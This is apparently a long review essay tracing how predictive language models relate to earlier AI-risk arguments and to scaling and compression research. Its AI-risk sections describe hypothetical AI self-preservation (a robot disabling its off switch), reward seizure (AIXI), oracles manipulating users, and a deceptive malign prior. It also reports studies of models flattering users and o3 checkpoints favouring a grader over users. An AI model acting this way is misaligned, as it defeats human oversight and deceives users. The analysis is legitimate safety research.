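Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped to design the test, wrote the 2022 retrospective with Marcus and two others. They concluded that language models had beaten the test without acquiring reliable common sense. In a 2011 email to Davis, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted that clever engineers would find tricks for this one kind of sentence and leave the problem of understanding untouched. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, also warned early on that a smart graduate student could probably solve the test, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built one of the first systems to do much better than chance.

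The retrospective's best evidence comes from researchers who made the test stricter. Existing models did significantly worse when these researchers corrected for lax scoring, leftover clues in the sentences and knowledge leaking from the training data. Models that chose the right noun often failed to pick the right explanation for the choice. But as Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge, the stricter tests were run on systems trained on labelled examples, so they provide little evidence about GPT-3.

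A fine-tuned model also soon came close to human performance on WinoGrande, a larger test with about 44,000 problems written by paid online workers. The model scored 91%, while people score 94%. The test's designers had used software to remove many problems that could be solved by simple patterns, but Kocijan and colleagues complain that many of the problems are badly written. In one, a waiter couldn't cover round tables with square tablecloths "because the tables/tablecloths were square", which gives the answer away.

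They also argued more broadly that someone who understands that a large object won't fit in a small container can use that knowledge to follow a film, load a van or program a robot, while a model might be able to use it only to resolve pronouns. That was a reasonable doubt about a system fine-tuned on pronouns. They suggested that better tests would have a machine answer open questions about a long document in its own words, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. By 2026 these are among the most ordinary uses of language models, so it is no longer plausible that the models learned only a trick for pronouns, although they still learned much less about loading a van than about describing how to do it.

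### Which objections remain

Several of Marcus's examples are now evidence against his view. A current chatbot can use "schmister" correctly after reading the definition once. He also asked how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes and wrote that no training set would provide the answer. Chatbots routinely give sensible advice on such problems, because people have written so much about bicycles and ropes.

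His complaint about data still applies in a changed form. A trained model can learn a new word from one sentence, but only after reading far more than any person. Kocijan and colleagues mention models that learned from half a trillion words, and later models have used trillions. Mahoney's estimate of how much language people hear comes to about 800 million words in 20 years, so even the half-trillion-word models used more than 600 times as many. The comparison isn't entirely fair because people also learn from seeing and touching things, which was Harnad's point.

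Reliability is still a problem too, although it now depends more on how a system handles its mistakes than on its score for single questions. A program that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish only 37% of 100-step tasks if it never corrects an error. Language models now complete long programming jobs, so they must make fewer mistakes than that or correct many of them. But they can still make elementary errors in otherwise expert work.

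A related weakness is that models guess when they lack the answer. Text on the web contains many more answers than admissions of ignorance, so a system trained to imitate it learns to supply an answer. Tests like the Winograd schemas reward guessing, because a guess is right half the time and "I don't know" scores nothing. Further training can reduce guessing but hasn't eliminated it. In Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, not knowing something was still one of the more reliable signs that a contestant was human.

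None of this affects Searle's argument, which already assumed a machine that passes the Turing test. He therefore had no reason to change his mind when language models passed it. He also argued that a program imitating every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain wouldn't understand Chinese, so looking inside the machine wouldn't settle the matter for him either.

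## What AI-risk writers expected dangerous AI to be, before 2018

Searle and Marcus doubted that machines trained on text would understand much. Writers on AI risk assumed that machines would one day surpass people at almost everything, and asked whether people would survive. Many of them worked for the Singularity Institute, a small charity in California that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), or with the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford. Most of their work was about agents that act on the world to achieve a goal, with prediction as one component. They also discussed systems that only predict or advise, usually as a possible safeguard.

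### Drives that follow from a goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would have certain tendencies unless their designers counteracted them. A system with a goal would try to improve itself, because a more capable system achieves more of its goal. For similar reasons, it would protect itself and acquire resources such as money and computing power.

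Suppose a robot's only goal is to win chess games. It expects to win 100 more this year if it stays on, but there is a 20% chance that its owner will switch it off today. If it does nothing, it can expect 80 wins. If it disables the switch and wins one fewer game as a result, it can expect 99. The robot will disable the switch even though it has no fear of death and no interest in its owner.

Omohundro also thought that a self-improving system would come to represent its goals as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. A system without consistent preferences can waste its resources. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money.

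In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, described AI as a powerful optimisation process and warned readers not to expect it to have human motives. One of his examples was a proposal to train an AI by rewarding it when people smile. A powerful enough system might maximise its reward by filling space with microscopic smiling faces. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known account of these ideas, Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. A machine with the goal of making paperclips might therefore turn the whole Earth into them.

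Omohundro's claim is narrower than the phrase "any design" suggests. Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, pointed out in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that Omohundro's paper defines an AI as a system with goals that it tries to achieve by acting in the world. A network learning to predict a fixed collection of text doesn't fit that definition, because its score depends only on the probabilities it gives to that text, and it can't act to change the text or obtain more computers.

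### AIXI and the reward button

These arguments were mostly informal, but the writers could examine an exact formula for AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky says that specialists can see from the equations that AIXI would try to take control of its own reward.

Suppose that people reward AIXI by pressing a button, that a million steps remain, and that good work earns a press on 60% of them. AIXI would then earn about 600,000 rewards by working honestly. If it had a 90% chance of seizing the button, and failure would earn nothing, it could expect about 900,000 rewards from trying. Because AIXI maximises its expected total reward, it would try to seize the button, and it would also have a reason to stop anyone from taking it back. If only ten steps remained and seizing the button took twenty, AIXI would keep working. Yudkowsky reports that, after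 discussions with the institute's staff, Hutter accepted that AIXI would kill its users and seize the button.

The formula also places AIXI outside its environment, so the agent can't represent its own computer as part of the world. Yudkowsky remarks that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head.

The danger in this example comes from maximising a reward over a long period. Solomonoff's predictor alone makes the same forecasts about the button but gains no reward by touching it. Leike and Hutter later showed that, with some choices of universal computer, AIXI would stick to almost any prescribed behaviour, so the conclusion is less general than it seemed in 2012.

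### Forecasts and simplifications

Nobody expected engineers to build AIXI, since no computer can run it. AI-risk writers used it because its behaviour follows from an equation. MIRI's researchers also did much of their work in formal logic, though they said that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist at Berkeley who joined OpenAI in 2017, recommends in *Against mimicry* falling back on maximisation when a machine can't imitate a person exactly. He calls it the only such response "which we really understand at the moment".

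Other statements were forecasts, including Omohundro's, which applied to AI as he defined it. Christiano made another in November 2016. He gave a chance of more than 10% to "prosaic" AGI, a machine that can replicate human behaviour but involves no fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. His reason was that learning algorithms with a lot of data and computing power had done surprisingly well over the previous thirty years. If such a machine became superhuman, he thought, its developers would most likely have trained it by reinforcement learning, because extending other methods beyond the human level would require new ideas. His examples were a system that learns to play games and an automated company that maximises its profit.

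*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Christiano and three others, brought the subject closer to ordinary machine learning. Its main example is a cleaning robot that learns from rewards. The robot might knock over a vase because the vase isn't part of its task, switch off its camera so that it no longer sees any mess, or try a wet mop on an electrical socket. The researchers chose this setting partly for convenience and partly as a modest forecast of where research was heading, since reinforcement learning looked increasingly promising and systems were becoming more autonomous.

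*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) objected that studies of superintelligence had typically assumed a rational agent with a utility function, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. The objection is fair to much of this literature. A proof about utility maximisers is useful even if nobody builds one, but using it to support a forecast also requires an argument that real systems will be maximisers, which the writers often left out.

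### Oracles and tools

Bostrom considered machines that only answer questions, which he called oracles. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016 and revised since, summarises his discussion. People can isolate an oracle fairly easily, and can sometimes check its answers with little effort. But an oracle with the goal of answering correctly might manipulate its users into asking easier questions. It might also try to control and simplify the world to make it easier to predict. Even an oracle that works as intended would give its owner great power.

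Karnofsky wanted a system with no such goal. He had first raised the idea with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. It doesn't drive the car, and it has no goal that tricking the user would serve. He argued that software generally works out which action would score highest, then either performs that action, as an agent does, or describes it to a person, as a "tool" does. Because nearly all software keeps these steps separate, he thought programmers could build even a very intelligent system as a tool, and that people should picture AGI this way by default. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone launched an all-powerful agent relying on a theory that its goals were safe, because nobody could test the theory first.

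Yudkowsky replied that a tool that plans better than any person is harder to specify than it sounds. It would need to understand what the user wants, model the world, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain the plan. He called all four parts "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they would work. Explanation alone is a serious problem, because the full justification for a pawn move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of possible continuations.

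A bad measure of success would also make the tool's answers dangerous. In an example that Yudkowsky took from a reader, someone asks for the cheapest way to eliminate a disease. The tool answers that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which makes the prediction true and eliminates the disease at no cost. Taylor et al. (2016) give a less contrived case, in which researchers ask a system for a plan to cure Parkinson's disease. The researchers would welcome a plan to rent more computers for the search, but one that spread robotic laboratories across the planet might find a cure and ruin the biosphere.

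Yudkowsky also denied that tools were the natural form of software. Computers reallocate memory without a user's permission, and factory robots move without first suggesting the movement to a worker. He argued that tools seem natural because people notice the programs that consult them.

In an earlier essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Good answers are a tiny fraction of possible answers, so something has to search for them. Language models showed that the search can take place outside the machine. During pretraining, people choose the text and an algorithm adjusts the weights, so the network doesn't choose what it learns from or how it learns. The argument fits later models better, because their developers use reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length before answering. Such a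 model in effect chooses which line of thought to pursue.

Pretraining supplied much of three of Yudkowsky's four magical parts: an understanding of requests, a broad if unreliable model of the world, and the ability to explain things in words. Planning, the fourth, was the weakest at first. So for a few years the most general AI systems were much closer to Karnofsky's tool than to a maximiser, but they lacked the transparent scoring of options that made Google Maps seem safe to him.

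### Why tools become agents

Gwern accepted that tools might be safer but argued that people wouldn't stick with them, partly for economic reasons. If human review takes up half the time of a process, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the whole. If people account for a share h of the time, better software can speed up the process by a factor of at most 1/h. As the software improves, the person becomes the main cause of delay and sometimes of error. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square.

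The essay's more original claim is that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. Suppose a learner has to find a material's melting point to within one degree, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. It needs on the order of a thousand tests if the temperatures are random, but only about ten if it can choose each temperature to halve the remaining range. Gwern's example from AI is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself. A purely predictive system also learns little about situations that experts avoid, because they rarely appear in its data.

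Gwern adds that an agent can do whatever a tool can, by taking no action except to answer. This shows that the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool, but not which is easier to build. In the years that followed, the broadest abilities came from networks that learned from a fixed body of text without choosing any of it. In 2020 Gwern admitted to having been wrong about scaling after years as a sceptic, and wrote that the case for intelligence through pretraining had "never struck me as convincing". To Gwern, it had resembled AIXI, which works only in theory.

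After GPT-3, Gwern added a passage to the essay revising the distinction between tools and agents. Bostrom and others had worried that a powerful tool might contain planning processes with dangerous aims of their own. Gwern had considered this mostly theoretical until GPT-3, trained only to predict text, proved able to play the part of an agent. People write about characters who want things and make plans, and a model has to continue those plans to predict this writing well.

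### Imitation and approval

Christiano looked for designs without any long-term goal, and two of his ideas resemble how companies later trained chatbots. In *How common is imitation?* (2016), he observed that imitation was already a dominant way of training machines, although few researchers called it that. Translation systems copy human translators, and object recognisers copy the people who label photographs. By the same reasoning, a language model imitates the people who wrote its training text.

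Imitation becomes risky when the machine is worse than the person it copies. A program that reproduces 95% of a grandmaster's moves may begin a sacrifice and then miss the one move that justifies it, so it would do better with a less ambitious plan of its own. *Against mimicry* argues more generally that when a system can't imitate exactly, the outcome depends on how it approximates.

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano proposed a machine, Arthur, that takes whichever action its overseer, Hugh, would rate most highly after long thought. Arthur doesn't have to pursue distant consequences, because Hugh considers them when rating actions. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur behaves lazily or clumsily, but doesn't conceal its mistakes to protect a goal. However, Arthur and Hugh both have to recognise a good action, so Arthur's decisions are limited by whichever of them is worse at it.

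The ratings still need care. Suppose that Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing if he drives across, and expects Hugh to know whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, Arthur will cross. He will wait if Hugh treats unnecessary caution as a very small fault:

| Ratings | Action | If the bridge would hold (99%) | If it would collapse (1%) | Expected rating |
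| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best action only | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Best action only | Wait | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Caution almost as good | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Caution almost as good | Wait | 0.995 | 1 | 0.995 |

As an easy case, Christiano imagined having a question-answering system that "can assign a probability to any natural language sentence", in other words a language model. The program would use it to estimate how highly Hugh would rate each action after a few hours' thought, then take the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano had therefore described a use for a powerful language model before anyone had one, although he treated it as a convenient assumption and didn't forecast that it would arrive first. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that a machine able to understand language as well as an adult would probably already have general human ability or be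 a short step away from it.

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train agents from human comparisons, and OpenAI used a version of it for ChatGPT in 2022. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (The New Atlantis, 2024) explains the method. People choose the better of two responses, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model so that its responses get higher predicted scores. Christiano had worried that records of what people approve of were much scarcer than records of which events lead to which. Pretraining eased this problem because the model already understood the responses and needed the comparisons only to learn which kind people prefer.

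He also foresaw the main fault, which is that a machine that maximises approval may find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he doesn't understand them. The New Atlantis reports that models trained this way tend to flatter their users and write long answers, because the people who compare responses prefer such answers. The training can also keep a model from showing what it knows. GPT-4 scored 90% on an economics exam before the training and 77% afterwards, although its average over many tests hardly changed.

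### A hazard in ideal prediction

Christiano also argued in 2016 that Solomonoff's predictor could itself be dangerous. Solomonoff induction weighs programs by their length and ignores how long they take to run. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. A very short program can simulate a whole universe with simple laws, and in some of these universes intelligent beings will evolve.
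2. The beings realise that their universe is one of the short programs that a Solomonoff predictor in another universe would take into account.
3. They find a part of their universe that such a program would probably read out as its prediction, and take control of it.
4. They use it to predict the other universe correctly, which keeps the program's weight high, until someone there relies on a prediction for an important decision. Then they give the answer that suits them.

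Xu uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, to estimate how short such a program could be. The rules, a starting pattern and a way of reading out the result might take about 16 bytes. Specifying the circumstances of an important decision in the predictor's world would take at least a million bytes, so the beings' universe adds very little to the total.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example of how people might expose themselves to this. They seal a person in a room for a year to think about a question, and at the start they ask the predictor what the person will write at the end. If the decision can't wait, they will act on the answer without checking it first.

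Solomonoff's limit on mistakes covers only the number of wrong guesses, so it doesn't prevent one from falling on the decision that matters. A program that gives a wrong answer with certainty loses all its weight afterwards, so the beings behind it get only one chance, which may be enough.

An obvious objection is that a program that predicts honestly and then lies must be longer than one that is always honest. Xu replies that nobody has to write the lie into the program, because the beings inside it decide to lie. A stronger objection is that Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that beings inside a program could therefore neither run it nor simulate anyone who does, and would have to approximate its behaviour. Cole Wyeth describes another doubt in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). If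 an ideal reasoner concludes that it may be living in someone's simulation, perhaps people should believe that too, in which case the prediction is not an attack. Wyeth has since moved part of the way towards Christiano's view.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject this argument and five others, including one that Yudkowsky made in 2008. They conclude that advanced systems trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. A trained network can't run whole universes, because it has a fixed amount of computation for each prediction. Christiano's argument shows that perfect prediction wouldn't by itself make a system trustworthy, but it gives little reason to fear existing language models.

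### Values learned from text

Much of the older literature treated human values as something programmers would have to define. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made this task look much easier. GPT-4 could judge ordinary situations about as well as a typical person, and anyone could consult it. If asked whether telling a patient that death is certain is a good way to eliminate a disease, it would answer no and give reasons. It had learned to make such judgments mostly by predicting what people write, well before any machine was powerful enough to endanger humanity.

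Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that they had always expected a superintelligent machine to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it act on them. Bostrom's book supports them on the first point. Bostrom writes that a machine told to make people happy may understand what its programmers meant and still pursue the goal they actually wrote. Barnett answered that his argument was instead about whether people could get a usable description of their values before such a machine existed.

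Barnett seems to be right on that narrower question. Christiano's proposal needed a system that could predict human approval, and Yudkowsky had counted understanding the user's wishes among the magical parts of a tool. Karnofsky had come close to the same idea in 2012. He noticed that programmers could judge the intelligence of Apple's Siri only by how helpful it was, and suggested that friendliness might end up "naturally and subtly baked in" to successful AI.

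But a model that judges plans well may still not be accurate enough to guide a powerful search. Suppose a model rates a million plans and makes one mistake, giving the top score to a disastrous plan. Someone who picks a sensible-looking plan at random will almost never choose the disaster, but a program that searches for the highest score will always choose it. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in the mid-2010s. Christiano thought that even a vague understanding of people was enough to know that they don't want to be killed, and that a machine starting from there would ask for guidance and improve. Yudkowsky expected a machine to learn a slightly wrong theory of what people want and act on it with fatal results. Language models' good answers to moral questions support Christiano's view, but they come from systems that mostly don't search very hard for extreme plans.

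In the later and more combative *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that no single text sets out a standard argument for AI risk that critics could answer. But the distinction between a machine that knows human values and one that acts on them is at least clear, and researchers can test it once they have agents to study.

### Reinforcement learning on top of prediction

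Language models became agents in roughly the way Gwern had expected. Karnofsky was right that choosing an action is a separate step from carrying it out. That separation made tools possible, but it also makes them easy to turn into agents. If a language model writes computer commands for a person to read, a few lines of code can run them automatically. Developers then used reinforcement learning to make the models better at long tasks. Gwern's essay now has a note from October 2025, "Roughly, yes", in answer to a question he had raised in 2020, whether people would soon use huge pretrained models as the backbone of a planning agent that learns thousands of tasks, such as coding, by reinforcement learning.

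The share of computing power that goes to reinforcement learning varies widely. When Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented a chart showing that reinforcement learning used about as much as pretraining. In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek said that training its V3.2 model after pretraining took more than 10% as much computing power as pretraining itself. Christiano was right that reinforcement learning would matter for reaching beyond human ability, but developers apply it to models that have already learned language and a great deal about the world from prediction.

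Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward in training, so it doesn't have to produce an agent whose goal is reward, as AIXI's in effect is. A model might earn high scores by trying to help users or by trying to work out what the grader will accept. These two kinds of model behave alike as long as the grader rewards what users want.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They used copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a single run of reinforcement learning, which included no safety training. They taught each copy that its grader preferred one kind of behaviour and its users or developers another, then tested which preference it followed. Copies from later in the run followed the grader's preference more often. This is some of the best evidence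 for the older writers' concern about reward, but it comes from one run, and following a grader's preference when instructions conflict is much less extreme than seizing the reward button.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical account of why some traits spread during such training. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. Suppose a model practises one game a thousand times. A trick that works only in that game can help every time. If the model plays a thousand different games once each, such a trick can help only once, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards can help every time. Developers vary the training tasks to produce general ability, but by this account the variety also favours reward-seeking.

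## Does better prediction bring more ability? Tests on language models since 2018

Mahoney, Hutter and Sutskever all expected machines to become more capable as they got better at prediction. Before 2018 they had little evidence beyond file sizes and one network that could judge product reviews. Since then, developers have trained much larger language models on much more text, so researchers can check whether models that predict better can also do more.

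### Scaling laws

Prediction itself improved very regularly with more data. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), at the Chinese company Baidu, trained networks on increasing amounts of data. In translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, the error followed a power law, which means that each doubling of the data reduced it by about the same percentage. For models that predicted words, each doubling cut the loss by about 5%. Better network designs lowered the error at every amount of data but hardly changed this percentage.

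Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found similar laws for the size of the network and for the computing power used in training. Jared Kaplan was then a physicist working with OpenAI, and later co-founded Anthropic. For a network with N parameters and plenty of data, their formula is

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where L is the average code length per token in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. The formula gives these values:

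| Parameters | Bits per token | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 3.43 | 10.8 |
| 10 billion | 2.88 | 7.3 |
| 100 billion | 2.42 | 5.3 |

Each tenfold increase in size cuts the code length by 16%. The largest network in the study had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the last two rows were forecasts. A company could use such forecasts to estimate the result of training a much bigger model before deciding whether to pay for it.

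The formula can't hold for networks of every size, because it implies that a big enough one would need almost no bits to encode text, and real text is never fully predictable. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind therefore added a constant in 2022 to represent the entropy of the text. They estimated it at 1.69 nats, or about 2.4 bits, per token of their training data. They also found that developers were making networks too large for the amount of text they used. Their model Chinchilla beat an earlier model four times its size after training on more than four times as much text.

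A scaling law forecasts only how well a model will predict text, not whether it will be able to translate or do arithmetic. The first good evidence about those abilities came from OpenAI's next two models.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, to predict the text of eight million web pages. Radford, Wu and colleagues then tested it on tasks without training it for any of them. They presented each task as text that a good continuation would answer. To get a summary, for example, they put "TL;DR:" after an article, because people online often write this before summarizing a long text.

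The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the word depends on everything before it, it was right 53% of the time, while the best earlier language model had scored 19%. Most of its other results were weak. Its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, and it correctly answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions. But the smallest version correctly answered less than 1% of them, so ability was growing as prediction improved.

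GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and its loss stayed close to the forecast. Users could show it a new task by putting a few examples in the prompt, without changing its weights. Given examples of addition, it got these results:

| Problem | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Two-digit addition | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 80% |
| Four-digit addition | 26% |
| Five-digit addition | 9% |

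Memorisation explains little of GPT-3's success at three-digit addition. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the test problems and found only 17. GPT-3 also answered 71% of the questions in a trivia test, but it did no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

The arithmetic results show how hard it is to forecast an ability from the loss. The next largest version, with 13 billion parameters, solved only about half of the two-digit problems, and smaller ones solved hardly any, although the loss had fallen smoothly as the models grew. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each digit right 60% of the time, it will get all four digits of a sum right only 13% of the time. At 90% per digit, the figure is 66%. Their argument makes the jumps less mysterious,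 but the ability still appears quite suddenly to someone who needs the whole sum to be correct.

### Text models that compress images and sound

If a good predictor of text has learned something general, it might also predict data that isn't text. Delétang and colleagues tried this with pictures and recorded speech. They cut both into pieces of 2,048 bytes, turned the bytes into text characters, and used Chinchilla's predictions for arithmetic coding. These are the compressed sizes, as a share of the original and without the weights:

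| Data | Chinchilla | Format designed for that data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pieces of photographs | 43.4% | 58.5% (PNG) |
| Recorded speech | 16.4% | 30.3% (FLAC) |

Chinchilla had learned mainly from text, and nobody adjusted its weights for this test. Delétang and colleagues attribute the result to in-context learning, the same ability that let GPT-3 learn a task from examples in its prompt. As Chinchilla processes the bytes of a picture, it uses regularities in them, such as the similar brightness of neighbouring points, to predict the rest. Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia compressed text well but failed on images and sound, so skill at predicting text doesn't always extend to other kinds of data.

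PNG is a fairly simple format from the 1990s, so beating it doesn't mean that Chinchilla understands what a photograph shows. As in the Wikipedia test, the result reverses once the compressed size includes the model's 140 gigabytes of weights. Chinchilla saves about 0.15 gigabytes more than PNG for each gigabyte of photographs, so it would have to compress more than 900 gigabytes of them to make up for its own size. For speech, the figure is about 1,000 gigabytes.

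Smaller models have reduced this problem but not removed it. In 2019, GPT-2 needed 0.93 bits per byte on enwik8. In 2026, the compressor Nacrith came within about 0.01 bits of that with a model less than a tenth the size. Neither figure includes the model's weights. Nacrith also gets some help from simple predictors that learn during compression. Its model may have seen many of the Wikipedia articles in enwik8 during training, whereas OpenAI had removed Wikipedia pages from GPT-2's training text.

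### Compression and test scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested how closely compression and ability are related in 31 public language models from different developers. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode recent web pages, program code and mathematical papers. They chose texts from after the models' training to limit the effect of memorisation. They then compared the results with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks for knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics.

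In each area, average scores rose almost linearly as code length fell, with a correlation of about −0.95 (negative because fewer bits mean better prediction). Squaring the correlation shows that a linear fit on code length accounts for about 90% of the variation in average scores. If intelligence means the average score on such tests, this is the best support so far for the claim that prediction skill measures intelligence, at least among language models.

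A correlation doesn't show that better prediction causes the higher scores, because a larger network and more varied text usually improve both. Prediction can also improve without a matching gain in ability, as it did in the Hutter Prize. The comparison included only models that had no training beyond pretraining, while most people use models with further training.

A 2024 study by Du, Zeng and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of prediction. They trained networks of several sizes on the same data and tested them repeatedly during training. Networks with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size or the amount of text they had been trained on. On some tests, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value. Size and the amount of training text therefore seem to affect scores mostly by changing the loss, as long as the kind of network and the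 kind of text stay the same.

A change in how developers train a network can improve its predictions while lowering its test scores. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained each network on 10 billion tokens from long Project Gutenberg books and varied only the window, which is how much of a book the network could see at once. Prediction was best with a window of about 8,192 tokens, but scores on tests of language understanding and knowledge peaked at about 2,048.

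Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that training puts less pressure on a network to store a fact in its weights if the network can often find the fact earlier in the text. If a novel mentions a character's home town in every chapter, a network with a long window can retrieve the town from an earlier chapter. This lowers the loss but doesn't help the network answer a short question that supplies no context. The networks were small, with at most 750 million parameters, and the short test questions may have favoured networks trained on short windows. Still, the result is a clear counterexample to the idea that networks with a lower code length always score higher.

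### Solving puzzles without pretraining

All these models learned from huge amounts of text, so their abilities might come from the text's contents and have little to do with compression itself. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) tested compression without any such data on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule, such as "shift every object right by one pixel", turns the first grid into the second. The solver must apply the rule to a new grid.

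Liao and Gu's program, CompressARC, looks for a short description of the whole puzzle with the missing grid filled in. A description that states the rule once is shorter than one that lists every coloured cell, and it also determines the missing grid. Searching through all short programs would take far too long, so CompressARC trains a small neural network on the one puzzle it is trying to solve:

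1. The network receives an array of random numbers and turns it into a probability for each colour in each cell of each grid.
2. The program calculates how many bits it would take to specify those random numbers, plus how many to correct the network's predictions for the grids it can see.
3. It adjusts the network and the distribution of the random numbers to reduce this total, and repeats the process 2,000 times, which takes about 20 minutes.
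4. It reads the answer from the network's predictions for the missing grid.

The missing grid doesn't count towards the total, so the network gets no direct information about it. The network can fill it in only by reusing what helped to compress the other grids.

CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles with two guesses each. Liao and Gu compare it with other methods, although the scores don't all come from the same set of puzzles:

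| Method | What it learned from | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary image network | The puzzle itself | 0.75% |
| CompressARC | The puzzle itself | 20% |
| Search through hand-written rules | Nothing | 40% |
| Best network trained only on ARC puzzles | Other ARC puzzles | 40.3% |
| System based on a large language model | Text from the internet | 87.5% |

The difference between 0.75% and 20% is impressive for a network with only 76,000 parameters. But much of the necessary knowledge was in the network's design. Liao and Gu built it to treat a puzzle the same way after a rotation, a reflection or a swap of colours, and gave it operations suited to grids, such as shifting by one pixel. They used ARC's training puzzles to improve this design, although the network itself never trained on them.

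CompressARC also isn't a strict compressor. A complete description of a puzzle would have to include the network's weights, but the program leaves them out of the total it minimises. At 16 bits each, the 76,000 weights take up 1.2 million bits, while an uncompressed grid of 30 by 30 cells in ten colours takes about 3,000 bits. Liao and Gu call their principle a feasible alternative way to produce intelligence. Their results show that a search for short descriptions can find some rules from two or three examples. However, a search through hand-written rules solved twice as many puzzles (on a different set), and both methods can only solve grid puzzles.

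### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 the relation between prediction and ability became a policy question. Pachocki's essay for OpenAI describes most other methods in modern AI as ways of "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large collection of data. It gives the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, figures that companies usually keep secret. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki wants developers to promise not to exceed shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they understand their models better and have better tools to monitor them. The essay doesn't propose a value for the first limit.

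A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards in place before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They suggested using Pachocki's measure for this.

The published figures are log-perplexities, another name for the loss. OpenAI measured them on program code from its own files that it had kept out of training. A Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level:

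| Log-perplexity | Ability |
| --- | --- |
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solving one long-open mathematical problem after another |

Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and says people don't yet have tests for them. This list was drawn up after the fact. In a comment quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Yudkowsky points out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit on perplexity could therefore slow developers down, but they couldn't use it to predict what a model just below the limit can do.

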